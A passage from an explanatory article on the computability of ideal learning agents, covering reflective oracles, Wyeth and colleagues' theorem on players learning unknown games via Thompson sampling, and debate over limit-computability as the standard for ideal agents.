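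(1 + V(a) − V(b))/2

and asks whether this is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle says yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may say either, but it always answers, and both actions are equally good.

The best response is therefore another strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out. Wyeth and colleagues also construct a mixture of the strategies in this class that itself belongs to the class. For each strategy, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it, as Solomonoff's prior does for computable measures. A player who responds optimally to this mixture has a grain of truth about opponents who do the same.

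Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that reflective oracles exist. The argument gave no method for approximating one, and it was unclear whether any were in the arithmetical hierarchy. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle for two possible outputs is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to any finite number of outputs. With such an oracle, the probability of each action in an exact best response is also limit-computable.

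This does not contradict the result that trial and error cannot maximise exactly for all limit-computable values. A player can use the oracle only for values that programs with the oracle can approximate to any requested precision, and some limit-computable values cannot be approximated this way.

### Learning to play unknown games

If all players know the game, repeat it forever, and respond optimally to the mixture, their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. The 2016 paper suggested this, but Wyeth and colleagues write that it neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supply the proof.

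In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show each side with probability 1/2. Kalai and Lehrer's players have no reason to randomize, since some deterministic strategy is always among the best. But a player who expects the opponent to show heads with probability 1/2 is indifferent between the two sides, and the oracle may then break the tie at random. A deterministic best response also exists, but the class need not contain it.

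If the players don't know the game, optimal responses may not be enough, because a player may consider it too risky to find out how it works. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. From time to time, the player draws an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. In the lever example, the player tries lever B with probability 0.1 at each draw, whatever the discount.

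Their main theorem is that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game with a given number of players. For any ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1 over time.

The theorem combines two kinds of convergence. The players learn during the game, and before each move an approximation of the oracle converges as computing time grows. In general, no program can compute how fast that approximation converges, so the theorem does not describe players who have to move after a computable amount of time. Wyeth and colleagues write that their solution can be approximated arbitrarily closely by computation, but a player could not tell how close an approximation was.

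All players also have to use the same reflective oracle. Many exist, and they can differ in how they settle ties and assign missing probability. Players with different oracles could mispredict each other, much as two agents with computable approximations of Solomonoff's prior may never agree.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas an agent thatthought the two choices were independent would defect.

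### Where to draw the line

Leike and Hutter require ideal agents, like ideal predictors, to be limit-computable. A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped.

One can also argue for a stricter line that admits only programs that halt with the answer. The user of a trial-and-error procedure has to choose a large enough number of stages without knowing what is large enough. One level up, as with the two nested limits for τ, the user has to choose two such numbers, and how large the second must be depends on the first. On this view, the important change is from no unknown number to one, and adding a second makes little further difference.

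The second number matters to someone who can leave a machine running and needs only its eventual answer. Trial and error converges to the right answer in every case. With two nested limits, no computable schedule for raising both numbers together works in every case, since such a schedule would make the answer limit-computable. But if the user has a deadline, neither kind of procedure guarantees a good answer, so the difference matters little.

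The ε-optimal agent described above switches fewer than 10,000 times when d is 1/1000, which also limits its total losses if each switch carries a penalty. Other limit-computable choices have no computable bound on the number of switches, but Leike and Hutter's standard does not distinguish between the two kinds. A bound is still a much weaker guarantee than halting, because the last switch may come arbitrarily late.

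The stricter requirement that a program halt does not guarantee that it is practical either, because it may run longer than anyone can wait. The agent that looks 44 steps ahead to find a 0.01-optimal action is computable, but even with only two actions and two percepts per step, it must consider 4^44, or about 3 × 10^26, possible histories. When a program halts, its user knows that the answer is final. At a deadline, the user can therefore tell whether there is an answer to rely on, but can't tell whether a provisional answer will change later.

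The stricter line would also exclude some familiar problems. Leike and Hutter point out that planning is undecidable for partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state.

A more practical version of the ideal agent would consider only environments whose programs are shorter than some length and run within some time limit. This agent is computable, but it takes longer to run than the programs it considers, so it cannot consider an environment that simulates it. It therefore cannot model other agents as capable as itself, which is the problem reflective oracles were meant to solve.

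An ideal agent can be useful even if nobody runs it. No actual player would compute a reflective oracle before making a move, but these oracles show that equally powerful agents can predict one another consistently if they may randomise. However, a result about one kind of ideal agent may not hold for agents with less computing power. For example, players with a limit-computable oracle avoid the contradiction in matching pennies that players limited to computable strategies face.
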